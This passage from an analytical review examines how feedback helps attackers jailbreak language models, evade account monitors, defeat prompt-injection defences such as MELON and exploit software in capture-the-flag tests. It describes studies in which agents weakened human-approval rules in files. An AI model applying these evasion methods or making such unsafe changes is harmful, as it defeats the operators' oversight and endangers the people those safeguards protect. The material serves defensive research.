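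An attacker who risks detection also can't make up for missing feedback with extra queries. In Canonne and Gur's decision tree, 1,023 fixed queries can replace ten adaptive yes-or-no queries. If each query has a 1% chance of alerting the operator, all ten adaptive queries go unnoticed 90% of the time, but all 1,023 fixed ones go unnoticed only about 0.003% of the time.

When the risk comes with each day rather than each try, the advantage shifts from the attacker who adapts, and so needs fewer tries, to the attacker with a list, who doesn't have to wait for replies. Suppose the owner of an online lock changes the combination with probability 10% each day. If the listening thief has to wait a day for each reply, the chance of getting in is 13%, the same as with the alarm. But a thief who can send all 10,000 combinations at once gets in on the first day without hearing any clicks.

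These calculations assume that detection ends the attack. If the attacker only loses an account, the listening thief can open another and continue with the digits already found. At a 10% risk per attempt, this thief sets off the alarm an average of 2.1 times before opening the lock, while the thief with the list sets it off 500 times. Closing accounts therefore stops an adaptive attacker only if new accounts are hard to get, or if the operator changes the system so that earlier discoveries no longer apply.

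### When every query starts from the beginning

The thief who listens can leave the first wheel in place while testing the second. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) analyses what happens when a learner cannot keep its progress this way.

The learner wants to find out how a language model behaves at one fixed prompt. The model writes its response one token at a time, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Each query makes the model start a new response. The learner may see the response and the probabilities of every possible next token at each point in it. The learner cannot steer the response or see how it would have continued after a different token.

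Suppose the model is one of two candidates, which behave identically except after certain openings. Let r be the probability that a fresh response reaches one of those openings, which is the same for both candidates. Rege proves that for any event E in the learner's transcript after n queries, such as a pattern that leads it to choose the first candidate,

|P₁(E) − P₂(E)| ≤ n·r,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of E under the two candidates. The proof is short. A response that misses the special openings gives the learner the same information under both candidates, and the chance that at least one of n responses reaches them is at most n·r. If r is one in a million, a thousand queries can change the probability of any verdict by at most one in a thousand.

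The bound applies to adaptive learners, but adapting doesn't help if each query already returns everything this kind of access allows, because the learner then has no choices to make between queries and is only taking more samples.

Rege calls this "no-reset" access, which can be confusing because every query does return the model to its starting state. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the environment is non-stateful. But the learner cannot save a position partway through and continue from there.

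Returning to saved positions can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. In one of Rege's examples, the model favours the correct token at each step of a hidden path, and chooses at random once it has left the path. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, the correct one has probability 1/2 at each step, and the path is 20 tokens long. A learner that always starts from the beginning needs at least 174,763 queries to tell apart, with a success rate of two thirds, two paths that differ only in the last token. A learner that can return to text it has already built and extend it by one token can recover the whole path with 99% probability from 2,000 samples. For a path of 40 tokens, the numbers are about 183 billion and 4,280.

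The theorem does not limit someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through conversation, because that person can change the prompt and so change r. It more closely fits an intruder whose first stage depends on luck. Suppose each try has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past the entrance, the intruder cannot improve those odds, and each failure sends them back outside. If each failed try also has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the intruder gets at most ten tries on average, and so has at most a 5% chance of getting in, however well they would adapt once inside.

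### Practising on a copy

An attacker who will meet the real target only once can still practise elsewhere. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who first gather information about the target, called *reconnaissance*, and then build a practice set that behaves like it. The attacker can reset the practice set, so the agent can fail on it as often as necessary. Wei and colleagues trained a model on its own successful practice runs and, separately, had it revise the agent's procedure for planning and tool use.

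Both methods improved the agent's first-try results on new tasks, but they needed a lot of compute. When compute was limited, methods that need resets during the attack itself produced larger gains. The practice and test tasks came from the same competition for school students, so the practice tasks probably resembled the target more closely than a copy of a stranger's network would resemble the real one.

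By practicing on a copy of the target and learning from the results, an attacker can turn an adaptive strategy into a fixed plan to carry out on the target itself. If an experiment starts only after this practice, feedback would seem to contribute nothing, even though the plan depended on feedback from the copy.

An attacker can learn from a copy only what it has in common with the target. A thief who buys the same model of lock can learn that the wheels click, but not the combination of somebody else's lock. A flaw in widely sold software may be the same everywhere, so an attack practised on a copy may need no further information. But if a plan depends on 50 details, and each has a 95% chance of being the same on the target, the plan works only 8% of the time. An attacker who can see and correct the mismatches on the real system then has a large advantage again.

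The operator of the real system can't observe or limit this practice. The operator can make practice less useful by setting up its systems in ways that outsiders can't reproduce, but its staff then have more variations to test and maintain.

### Giving away less and allowing fewer tries

An operator can weaken the feedback loop by making refusals less informative, since by the guessing bound, fewer bits of feedback allow less adaptation. This also hurts honest users. When the system refuses a harmless question, the user can't tell what to change, and a programmer can't easily fix a fault from a message that only reports failure.

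Short replies alone are not enough to stop a determined attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that defeated two leading developers' safeguards while receiving only one bit of information per query. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags, on accounts that were exempt from bans. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concludes that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as judging single interactions.

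A limit on queries works even when the operator can't recognise an attack. It can also be stricter than an alarm that allows the same number of tries on average. With a 10% alarm, the thief who listens gets at most ten tries on average and succeeds 13% of the time. With a fixed limit of ten tries, the same thief succeeds only 2.1% of the time. The alarm is less strict because it sometimes stays silent for more than ten tries, which can give the thief enough time to finish. The thief with the list succeeds 0.1% of the time under either measure.

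The limit has to be well below the number of tries the attacker needs, and the thief who listens never needs more than 40. Honest users, however, may need far more than that. If the combination stays the same, a daily limit only slows the attack, and a limit per account does little against someone with many accounts. Locking an account after a few failures also lets anyone shut out its owner by typing wrong passwords.

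### Reviewing a whole account

An operator who keeps a record of each account can act on signals too weak to justify a ban on their own. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. An honest user who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so closing accounts at the first flag would ban most honest heavy users. If the operator waits for ten flags, the chance of wrongly closing this user's account falls to about one in nine million, assuming the errors are independent.

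The delay also helps attackers. If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of being flagged, the attacker succeeds 9.2% of the time when the first flag ends the attack and 62% of the time when it takes ten flags to end it.

False alarms are also unlikely to be independent, because a security researcher may send requests every day that resemble attacks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors with memory of earlier messages were better than those without it at recognising harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts. But many monitors flagged between 15 and 57% of harmless conversations that resembled harmful ones, against a target of at most 10%. The conversations were synthetic, so the rates in real traffic may differ.

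Attackers can also divide a task between accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that groups similar requests from different users. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

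In simulated traffic, this monitor detected divided attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers refining a prompt reused variants of it across accounts. Attempts in an adaptive search tend to resemble each other, so a defender can link them.

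Groups of honest users can resemble each other too. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts and training another model on them. Suppose some honest group sends queries that look exactly like such a campaign in 20% of weeks. A monitor that may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks can then detect the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks when it is active.

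If there is some difference, the defender can detect it by watching for longer. Khilar measures the weekly difference between traffic with and without a campaign by its relative entropy, D, which is 0 when the two are statistically identical. The best monitor with a false-alarm rate of α needs about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks on average. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves D by behaving more like ordinary users doubles the wait but remains detectable.

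On 17 weeks of real chat traffic with simulated campaigns added, Khilar's group monitor detected simple copying campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately had detected almost none in earlier tests. But honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from several accounts set off the group monitor about as often as real copying did. The campaigns also made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts, far more than a large provider would see. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

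Monitoring over weeks requires the operator to keep records, which conflicts with *zero data retention*, a promise to business customers to delete their requests and answers after processing. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has to keep data for a time because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. It therefore introduced 30-day retention with its model Fable 5, which many customers, especially in regulated industries, found difficult to accept. Anthropic's new system lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, where automated monitoring searches a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to their staff.

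OpenAI has offered businesses an alternative to Anthropic's data retention rule, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look across related interactions for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, and customers who appeal can choose to share the underlying records. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so it is unclear how much misuse these systems catch.

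Stricter monitoring also interrupts honest work. For its Astra model, OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky and gives the monitors of high-risk users more context. The company acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's extra safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

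Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of any of its policies, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000, or 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some wrongly banned users may not have appealed.

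## Getting past a model's safeguards: what conversation and tools add

Monitoring accounts for weeks is expensive, and it is more worthwhile if attackers gain from long exchanges. Researchers usually measure that gain by attacking the same model with single messages and with conversations, then comparing the *attack success rate*, the share of forbidden goals or attempts on which an attack succeeds according to a stated test. The rate is often much higher for conversations.

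### From 35% to 86%

In *AutoAdv* (2025), Reddy, Zagula and Saban had one language model attack others. The attacker reworded a forbidden request and sent it. If the target refused, the attacker read the refusal and wrote a follow-up in the same conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, single messages succeeded 35% of the time, and conversations of up to five messages succeeded 86% of the time. Reddy and colleagues attributed the difference to the attacker's use of the replies and to a gradual weakening of the target's defences.

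The conversations succeeded about 2.5 times as often, but they also gave the attacker five attempts instead of one. If each message independently had a 35% chance of success on every goal, five messages would succeed 88% of the time even if the attacker ignored the replies. If a message always worked for 35% of the goals and never worked for the rest, five messages would still succeed only 35% of the time. The extra attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the increase or none of it.

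Other data suggest something in between. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent sets of prewritten conversations to five models and tried each conversation up to ten times. Where a set succeeded on 34 to 41% of first tries, it reached 50 to 78% within five tries, compared with about 90% if the tries were independent. Repeating one script would therefore probably not have raised AutoAdv's success rate to 86%. A list of five different messages might have, since a model that refuses one wording may comply with another, but Reddy and colleagues did not test such a list. Their program also kept a record of what had worked on earlier goals, so even its opening messages could draw on feedback.

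Most studies use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count, and the choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of attack. The conversations in MultiBreak had a success rate of 83% against a small DeepSeek model when judged by Llama Guard, and 27% when judged by a model based on GPT-4o mini. When people rated a sample of the answers, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13% of the time. But of the answers that people considered harmless, Llama Guard counted 60% as harmful.

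### The same budget and the same judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published conversation attacks on the same 159 forbidden goals, holding the number of attempts and the judges constant. Each attack had at most ten exchanges with the target and could not restart, and a success counted only if three judges agreed.

Both controls made a large difference. Against GPT-4o, an attack called ActorBreaker succeeded on 65% of the goals with up to 50 exchanges, but on 31% with ten. An attack called FITD succeeded on 87% of the goals against the same model according to its own judge, but on 18% according to all three judges.

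Two of the five attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, base each message on the conversation so far. The other three, ActorBreaker, FITD and CoA, use messages planned before the conversation begins. The table shows the best result for each type of attack under the strict conditions.

| Target | Best responsive attack | Best pre-planned attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 44.7% | 1.5 |
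| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 11.3% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 40.3% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 34.6% | 1.3 |

The responsive attacks did better than the planned conversations on all four models. The ratio was largest for GPT-5, the most resistant model, where responsive attacks achieved 40 goals and planned conversations achieved 18. Planned conversations rarely worked on GPT-5, which left the most room for improvement.

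These ratios are only suggestive, because the attacks differ in more than their use of replies. Crescendo and XTeaming may use more effective messages, in which case the table overstates the value of feedback. The table could also understate that value, because the pre-planned attacks use some feedback too, revising messages that fail.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. Success fell substantially when they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages, and changed less when they replaced the parts that revise a failed message or decide when to retry. This fits the idea that reading the conversation helps an attacker write the next message, but doesn't prove it, because the replacement parts also differed in other ways. An attack that combined parts of Crescendo and XTeaming beat both on 19 of 21 models, so neither was close to the best possible adaptive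 strategy.

### Conversations written in advance

An attacker that plans a conversation well enough in advance can beat attackers that read the replies. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to write an entire conversation before seeing any answer. During training, a program ran the attacker's conversations against a practice target, and another model scored the final answers. The attacker learnt to write more conversations like those that scored well.

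This attacker succeeded on 75% of single tries at forbidden goals it had not trained on, averaged over three targets. Crescendo, the best of the responsive attacks, succeeded on 41%. That average is unfair to Crescendo, because Feng and colleagues had it write its messages in conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, then reused them unchanged against the other two targets. On GPT-4.1 mini, where Crescendo did respond to its target, the planned conversations still succeeded more often, 80% to 48%.

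The planned conversations had a smaller lead over Crescendo on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that resisted most attacks. One judge put the success rates at 39% for the planned conversations and 35% for Crescendo, and another put both at 15%. Here too, Crescendo's messages came from conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, so an attacker that responded to the target might have beaten the planned conversations.

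An attacker who sees the replies could always match this by sending the same planned messages, but the responsive attackers in this comparison had no such plan. Feng and colleagues also think the replies sometimes misled these attackers. If the target answers an early message with something harmless but related, an attacker that builds on this answer may end up discussing the harmless topic.

The planned conversations also show that sending several messages can help even when the attacker ignores the replies. When Feng and colleagues varied the maximum length, attacks on a small model succeeded more often as the limit rose to seven messages, then less often at ten. They suspect that their attacker, a model with only 3 billion parameters in this test, could not write good ten-message plans.

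*M2S* (2025) merged the messages of jailbreak conversations into single prompts, which worked about as well as the conversations, and better on some models. These attacks evidently didn't need the target's intermediate answers. But someone had to write the conversations first, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could have found the single prompts without them.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, compared single-message and multi-turn attacks more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to talk an AI agent into using its tools in ways it would normally refuse. The test environment recorded whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, so success did not depend on a judge's opinion. The success rate during training peaked at 73.1% for an attacker limited to one message and 77.4% for an attacker allowed up to three turns. Both ended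 up sending similarly short messages, although the single-message attacker had room for much longer ones.

In the same study, on 41 tasks kept out of training, the untrained attacker succeeded on 1.7% of its tries, and at least once in ten tries on 15% of the tasks. The trained attacker succeeded on 67% of single tries. Ten tries instead of one multiplied the untrained attacker's success rate by about nine, and training multiplied the single-try rate by about 39. The extra turns multiplied the trained attacker's peak rate by only 1.06, but three turns leave little room to adapt, and Nellessen and Kachman made this comparison against only one target.

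Most of the target models so far date from 2024 and 2025. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacker succeeded in four, three of them with the first message. In the fourth, the target refused at first but complied when the attacker presented the request differently.

Nine more rounds raised the success rate only from 20% to 27%. One more success or failure would change the ratio between these rates considerably. The attacker was also poorly suited to long conversations, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and it refused three times to write an attack.

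### When the adapting happens

Feng and colleagues' planned conversations each send the target a fixed sequence of messages, but a long adaptive process produced those sequences. Attackers can learn from results at four different times.

| When the attacker adapts | What it learns from | What the operator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| during a conversation | the target's replies so far | a single conversation |
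| between attempts | earlier failures on the same goal | a series of related conversations |
| while training the attacker | practice runs against some model | nothing, if the attacker runs that model itself |
| when designing the attack for a defence | published descriptions, code or tests on a copy | nothing before the attack begins |

An experiment that compares conversations with single messages mainly measures the first of these. In Nellessen and Kachman's experiment, for instance, the single-message attacker had already practised against the model it later attacked, so the small gain from extra turns doesn't show that feedback was of little use to it.

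Such practice carries over to some models but not others. The attacker that Nellessen and Kachman trained against a Qwen model succeeded in 56% of its attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in its training. Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, it succeeded in 1% or less and did worse than the untrained attacker. Someone trying to attack one of those three would need to practise on a more similar model or adapt to the target itself.

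A responsive attacker can also succeed with a weak strategy if it gets enough tries. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with the same general strategy and more randomness in the wording, it eventually succeeded about as often as XTeaming's, which used a different prepared strategy for each run. Repeated runs gave Crescendo the variety that XTeaming got from planning. Testers who allow only one conversation per goal will miss this benefit of repetition, and those who allow many may mistake it for skill in conversation.

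### Attacks designed for a particular defence

The largest differences between fixed and adaptive attacks come from tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero for the attacks they tried.

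They used automated search, reinforcement learning, methods based on the model's internal gradients, and a public contest with more than 500 participants. The automated methods all repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to propose better prompts.

Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions so that an agent can distinguish them from other text it reads. Known attack prompts from a standard test succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters that screen for malicious text let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

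The 48-fold rise from 2% to 96% isn't an adaptivity gap, because the known prompts were far weaker than the best fixed attack. Many developers had used such prompts to build their defences, so those defences stopped them. The adapted attacks also had far more attempts, and those against filters could use the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Such detailed scores can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, as the measurements of bits leaked per query showed.

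Tests of a defence called MELON show how much knowing its design helped an attacker. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the text it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it could look for instructions that take effect only in the first run. Knowing the design therefore multiplied the success rate by 1.25 for an attacker that was already learning from its failures. The benefit would probably be greater for an attacker with only a few tries, who can't discover such a weakness by searching.

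On a selection of the defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in every case. The participants had less feedback than the search, but there were hundreds of them, and a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The result shows that a large group of people can get past these defences, but it is weak evidence of how likely any one person is to do so.

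Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could withstand a determined attacker at all. The attacks' success rates therefore don't show how long a defence would delay an attacker who has to search on the real system and risks detection with every failure.

An attacker who can practise on a copy avoids this risk. For example, someone writing a prompt injection can run the same kind of agent with the same published defence and try different instructions until some work, so making the real system's errors less informative does not stop the attack. A developer who tests a defence only against a fixed list of old prompts will not find this weakness.

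### When the model can act

A jailbroken agent may change a file or send a message before anyone reads its answer. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boiling the Frog* that what an agent says may not match what it does. It may write a reassuring reply while weakening an approval rule, or write something harmful without changing anything.

Their test therefore inspects files. A simulated office worker sends an agent a script of up to 20 requests. Most are harmless edits, but one would leave a file in an unsafe state, for example by removing a requirement for human approval before a company releases a new system. Nine models made the unsafe change in 44% of cases overall, with rates from 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

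A model that refuses to write harmful text may still carry out a harmful action. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 8.9% of cases in a separate text-only test, and in 40% of cases in the office test. Bisconti and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals in conversation may carry over poorly to work with tools. The comparison is weak evidence because the two tests contain different requests and the 40% comes from only about ten scripts. Changing a line in a safety procedure also looks much more like ordinary office work than a question about weapons does. A better test would give the same model the same request twice, asking it once to describe the change and once to carry it out.

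Since the office worker's messages follow a script, the attacker in this test learns nothing from the agent's replies. Even so, the earlier conversation seems to affect whether the attack succeeds. Scripts succeeded more often when the unsafe request came after some harmless work than when it came in the first message, and most often when it came between the third and tenth messages. But the early and late requests differed, so what the scripts asked for may explain some of this difference.

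*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker that responds to the agent's answers. The system, STING, divides a harmful task into stages and invents a character to make the requests. After each answer, one model checks for a refusal and another checks whether the agent has completed the current stage. The attacker uses their comments to decide what to write next. STING tries up to ten plans for each task, with up to ten messages each.

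The researchers used tasks from AgentHarm, a standard test of whether agents help with harmful work. Its score measures how many of the required steps an agent carries out correctly. With Qwen3-Next as the agent, the score was 35.1 out of 100 for single requests and 72.7 for STING. STING raised the score on every model tested, according to the conference slides by Tarun, Mandal and colleagues.

As with AutoAdv, the doubling combines several advantages. STING could send up to 100 messages where the comparison allowed one, it hid the task's purpose by dividing the task up, and it read the replies. The number of plans seems to matter least, since the score was already 67.8 with five plans. More messages and feedback are not enough by themselves. XTeaming also responds to its target over several turns, but when Talokar and colleagues gave the agent the same tools, it scored only 27.0 with five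 plans, lower than the score for asking once.

XTeaming's designers built it to get harmful text out of chatbots, whereas an AgentHarm task requires particular actions, often in a particular order. Much of STING's success may therefore come from dividing the task into stages well. The researchers could have tested how much the replies contribute by sending each plan's messages in a fixed order without reading the replies.

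They did introduce a measure that takes account of how quickly an attack succeeds. Let D(s) be the share of tasks on which the attack has succeeded by the time it has tried s plans. The *restricted mean jailbreak discovery* is the sum

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10).

An attack that succeeds on 70% of tasks with its first plan and on no further tasks after that has a value of 7. If it succeeds on no tasks until its tenth plan, and then on 70%, the value is 0.7. Both attacks have the same final success rate, but the second would usually fail against an operator who closes accounts after a few suspicious conversations.

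### Having tools and seeing what they return

Some harmful actions need tools but no feedback. For example, sending a prepared message to a named colleague takes a single command, and one of Nellessen and Kachman's tasks was of this kind. Hiding a command's results from the agent would not reduce this danger.

In the office test of Bisconti and colleagues, by contrast, the agent needs both its tools and their results for most tasks. Its three tools list the files in a folder, read a file and replace a file's contents. To change one line without reading the file, the agent would have to guess all the other lines, so a list of commands written in advance would usually fail. The user, however, can follow a script, much like the author of a prompt injection.

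The software that connects a model to its tools can also change the outcome. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex through OpenAI's own Codex software instead of their simple test program, the share of unsafe changes fell from 23% to 4%. But the agent also stopped making most of the harmless changes, and its score for completing harmless changes while avoiding unsafe ones fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. A low rate of harm may therefore mean only that the agent could do little in that setting. For Claude Haiku 4.5, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code slightly raised the share of unsafe changes, from 21% to 24%.

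Tool results also lengthen an agent's transcript. Nellessen and Kachman cite earlier research in which long transcripts weakened models' safeguards, and an agent that searches the web or reads a folder of documents soon has a long one. If such an agent refuses less often than a chatbot, the cause may be the added text rather than the agent's freedom to choose what to read next. Researchers could test this by giving a second agent the same documents at the start, with no search tool. If the second agent refused just as rarely, choosing documents step by step would not have affected the first agent's refusals, though it might still have helped that agent find what it needed for the task.

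## Finding and exploiting software flaws

An agent that no longer refuses harmful requests still has to be able to carry them out. To break into a computer, it has to find a flaw (a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended) and then exploit it on the actual target. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that attackers can always tell from the target itself whether this has worked, because they are either in the system or not. Ransomware alone earns criminals over $1 billion a year, which can pay for many attempts.

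Attackers can also often practise on a copy of the target, and a failed command usually returns an error message giving the reason for the failure. Agents that break into systems after many attempts may be using these messages, or they may succeed just because they try many times.

### Ten attempts, with and without advice

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment that can separate the two. They gave an open model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a set of tools and had it play capture-the-flag, a security contest in which the player must find a hidden string of text, the flag. The puzzles came from three collections: 90 usable ones from a contest for high school students (54 kept for practice and 36 used for testing), 200 from a contest at New York University, and 40 from Cybench, which draws on four other contests. In each run the agent could take up to 20 actions and saw the result of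 each.

The agent solved 58% of these 36 puzzles in a single run. Wei and colleagues found that an attacker with eight hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, could improve that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The eight hours would cost less than $36. They tried five ways of improving the agent. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of unsolved puzzles.

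| Change | What it draws on | Share of the 36 puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | nothing from earlier runs | 58% after one run, 81% after ten |
| More rounds per run | replies within the run | 48% with 10 rounds, 55% with 20, 58% with 30 |
| Prompt refinement | earlier failed runs on the same puzzle | 55% after one run, 81% after ten |
| Self-training | successful runs on practice puzzles | 55% before, 53% after |
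| Workflow refinement | scores on practice puzzles | 55% before, 63% after |

The unimproved agent has two figures, 55% and 58%, because they come from different batches of runs. The self-training result is puzzling because Wei and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that self-training consistently helped.

In prompt refinement, after an unsuccessful run, the same model reads the record of that run and writes itself a short note listing one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next run starts afresh with this note added to the task. Prompt refinement and repeated sampling get the same number of runs, so comparing them shows how much the notes help.

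The notes helped very little. After ten runs, the agent with notes had solved 81.4% of the 36 puzzles on average, and the agent without notes had solved 80.6%, a ratio of 1.01. Repetition alone raised the solve rate from 58.1% to 80.6%, which is 22.5 of the 23.3 points gained with notes, or about 97%. The notes may have helped slightly more than this, since the agent that used them began with an unluckier batch of runs. Their advantage was largest after five runs, at 2.4 percentage points.

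Failures caused by wrongly formatted commands fell from 2.9 puzzles to 0.2 with notes, and from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain repetition. Wei and colleagues suggest that the notes taught the agent the correct format, but the second drop happened without them. The notes seem to have helped more when the agent got stuck repeating itself. Those failures fell from 0.9 puzzles to 0.6 with notes and from 0.9 to 0.8 without, though both drops are a fraction of a single puzzle.

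Runs with notes also use more of the eight-hour budget. Wei and colleagues estimate that it covers 33 plain runs or 15 with notes, so one run with notes uses about as much as 2.2 plain runs. Four runs with notes therefore use about as much as nine plain runs, but they left 8.9 puzzles unsolved, compared with 7.3 for the plain runs. The comparison is rough, because later runs use less of the budget once the solved puzzles drop out. Still, it casts doubt on Wei and colleagues' conclusion that prompt refinement carries the highest risk of the five methods.

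Even after ten runs, a fifth of the puzzles remained unsolved, so some were probably beyond this model. It solved very few puzzles in the harder collections. Of the 200 university puzzles, it solved about 6.5 per run with 20 rounds and 6.8 with 30.

These findings concern feedback *between* runs. Within each run, the agent always saw the output of its commands, and Wei and colleagues did not test it without that output. A list of 20 commands written in advance would probably have solved few of the puzzles, because the agent usually has to open the supplied files to learn what kind of puzzle it has. Feedback within a run may therefore have been essential, even though learning from one run to the next added almost nothing.

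Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 30 raised the success rate by ten percentage points, but going beyond 40 brought no further gain. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating the same output at round five and continued until the end, much like Gumaan's smaller models.

### Repairing a program or writing another

Programming gives a cleaner comparison, since a model can write a whole program without feedback and tests can check it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of using the same number of attempts. The model either wrote independent programs, or wrote a few, read the error messages, explained what had gone wrong and repaired them.

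On 300 programming problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4's results depended on how Olausson and colleagues divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs. A first draft may be so far from a solution that no repair can fix it. The researchers found that using attempts for more first drafts consistently helped more than using them for more repairs.

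GPT-4's weak point in repairing its own programs was diagnosing the errors. Olausson and colleagues had 16 programmers comment on 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, then had GPT-4 repair the programs using either these comments or its own. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's comments and 52.6% of the time with the programmers', which is 1.58 times as often. GPT-4's comments never expressed doubt and were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers'. The error messages were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how GPT-4 and the programmers interpreted them.

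These models are now three years old, but Dong and Shigida's later contest results, in which independent attempts beat debugging at equal cost, suggest that the problem has outlasted them. It may be partly due to the nature of contest problems, where a program either passes or fails and a failed test gives little indication of whether the general approach is sound.

### When a score shows progress

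Feedback can be much more useful when it shows how close an attempt came to succeeding. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 designs the training of a simulated learner by writing two short programs, one that determines what the learner can observe and one that determines when it receives a reward. A computer then trains the learner from scratch and measures how often it completes its task.

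In the search that uses feedback, the model starts each new design from an earlier one. It sees that design's score, the best designs so far and the errors in recent failures. After 30 designs, the best one reached 97% on a medium task, in which the learner has to put one object next to another, and 76% on a hard task with several steps in several rooms. Jaswal and colleagues also had the model produce 30 independent designs for each task without feedback, and these averaged 2.1% on the medium task and 0.8% on the hard one.

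Those numbers compare the best design from the search with the average independent design, so their ratios, 46 and 95, can overstate the benefit of feedback. An engineer with 30 independent designs would test them all and use the best. Jaswal and colleagues state that the best independent design also fell far short in every case, but they show its score only in a chart. Because no score can be negative, the best of 30 can score at most 30 times the average, which is 63% on the medium task and 24% on the hard one. The search therefore did at least 1.5 times as well as the best independent design on the medium task and at least 3.2 times as well on the hard one. The true ratios are probably larger, since these limits assume that the other 29 designs scored zero.

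The result on the hard task was also lucky. When Jaswal and colleagues ran the search five times, all five runs reached between 87% and 100% on the medium task. On the hard task, two runs reached 76% and 69%, but the other three stalled below 10%, so the average was between 29% and 35%. A search that stalls below 10% may be no better than picking the best of 30 independent designs.

Even with these corrections, feedback helped far more here than it did with GPT-4's contest programs, probably because the score gives partial credit. If a change raises the score from 5% to 30%, the model can keep that change and alter something else. Breaking into a network often provides similar feedback, because each newly opened account or machine is visible progress, but attacks on many single flaws have no visible effect until every detail is right.

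### Varying what the agent is told

A third experiment changes the amount of feedback directly. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had seven models write firmware, the software inside devices, for simulated equipment such as a pump and a pressure vessel. Each model attempted five tasks three times at each of four levels of feedback. The researchers used hidden tests to determine whether the firmware worked.

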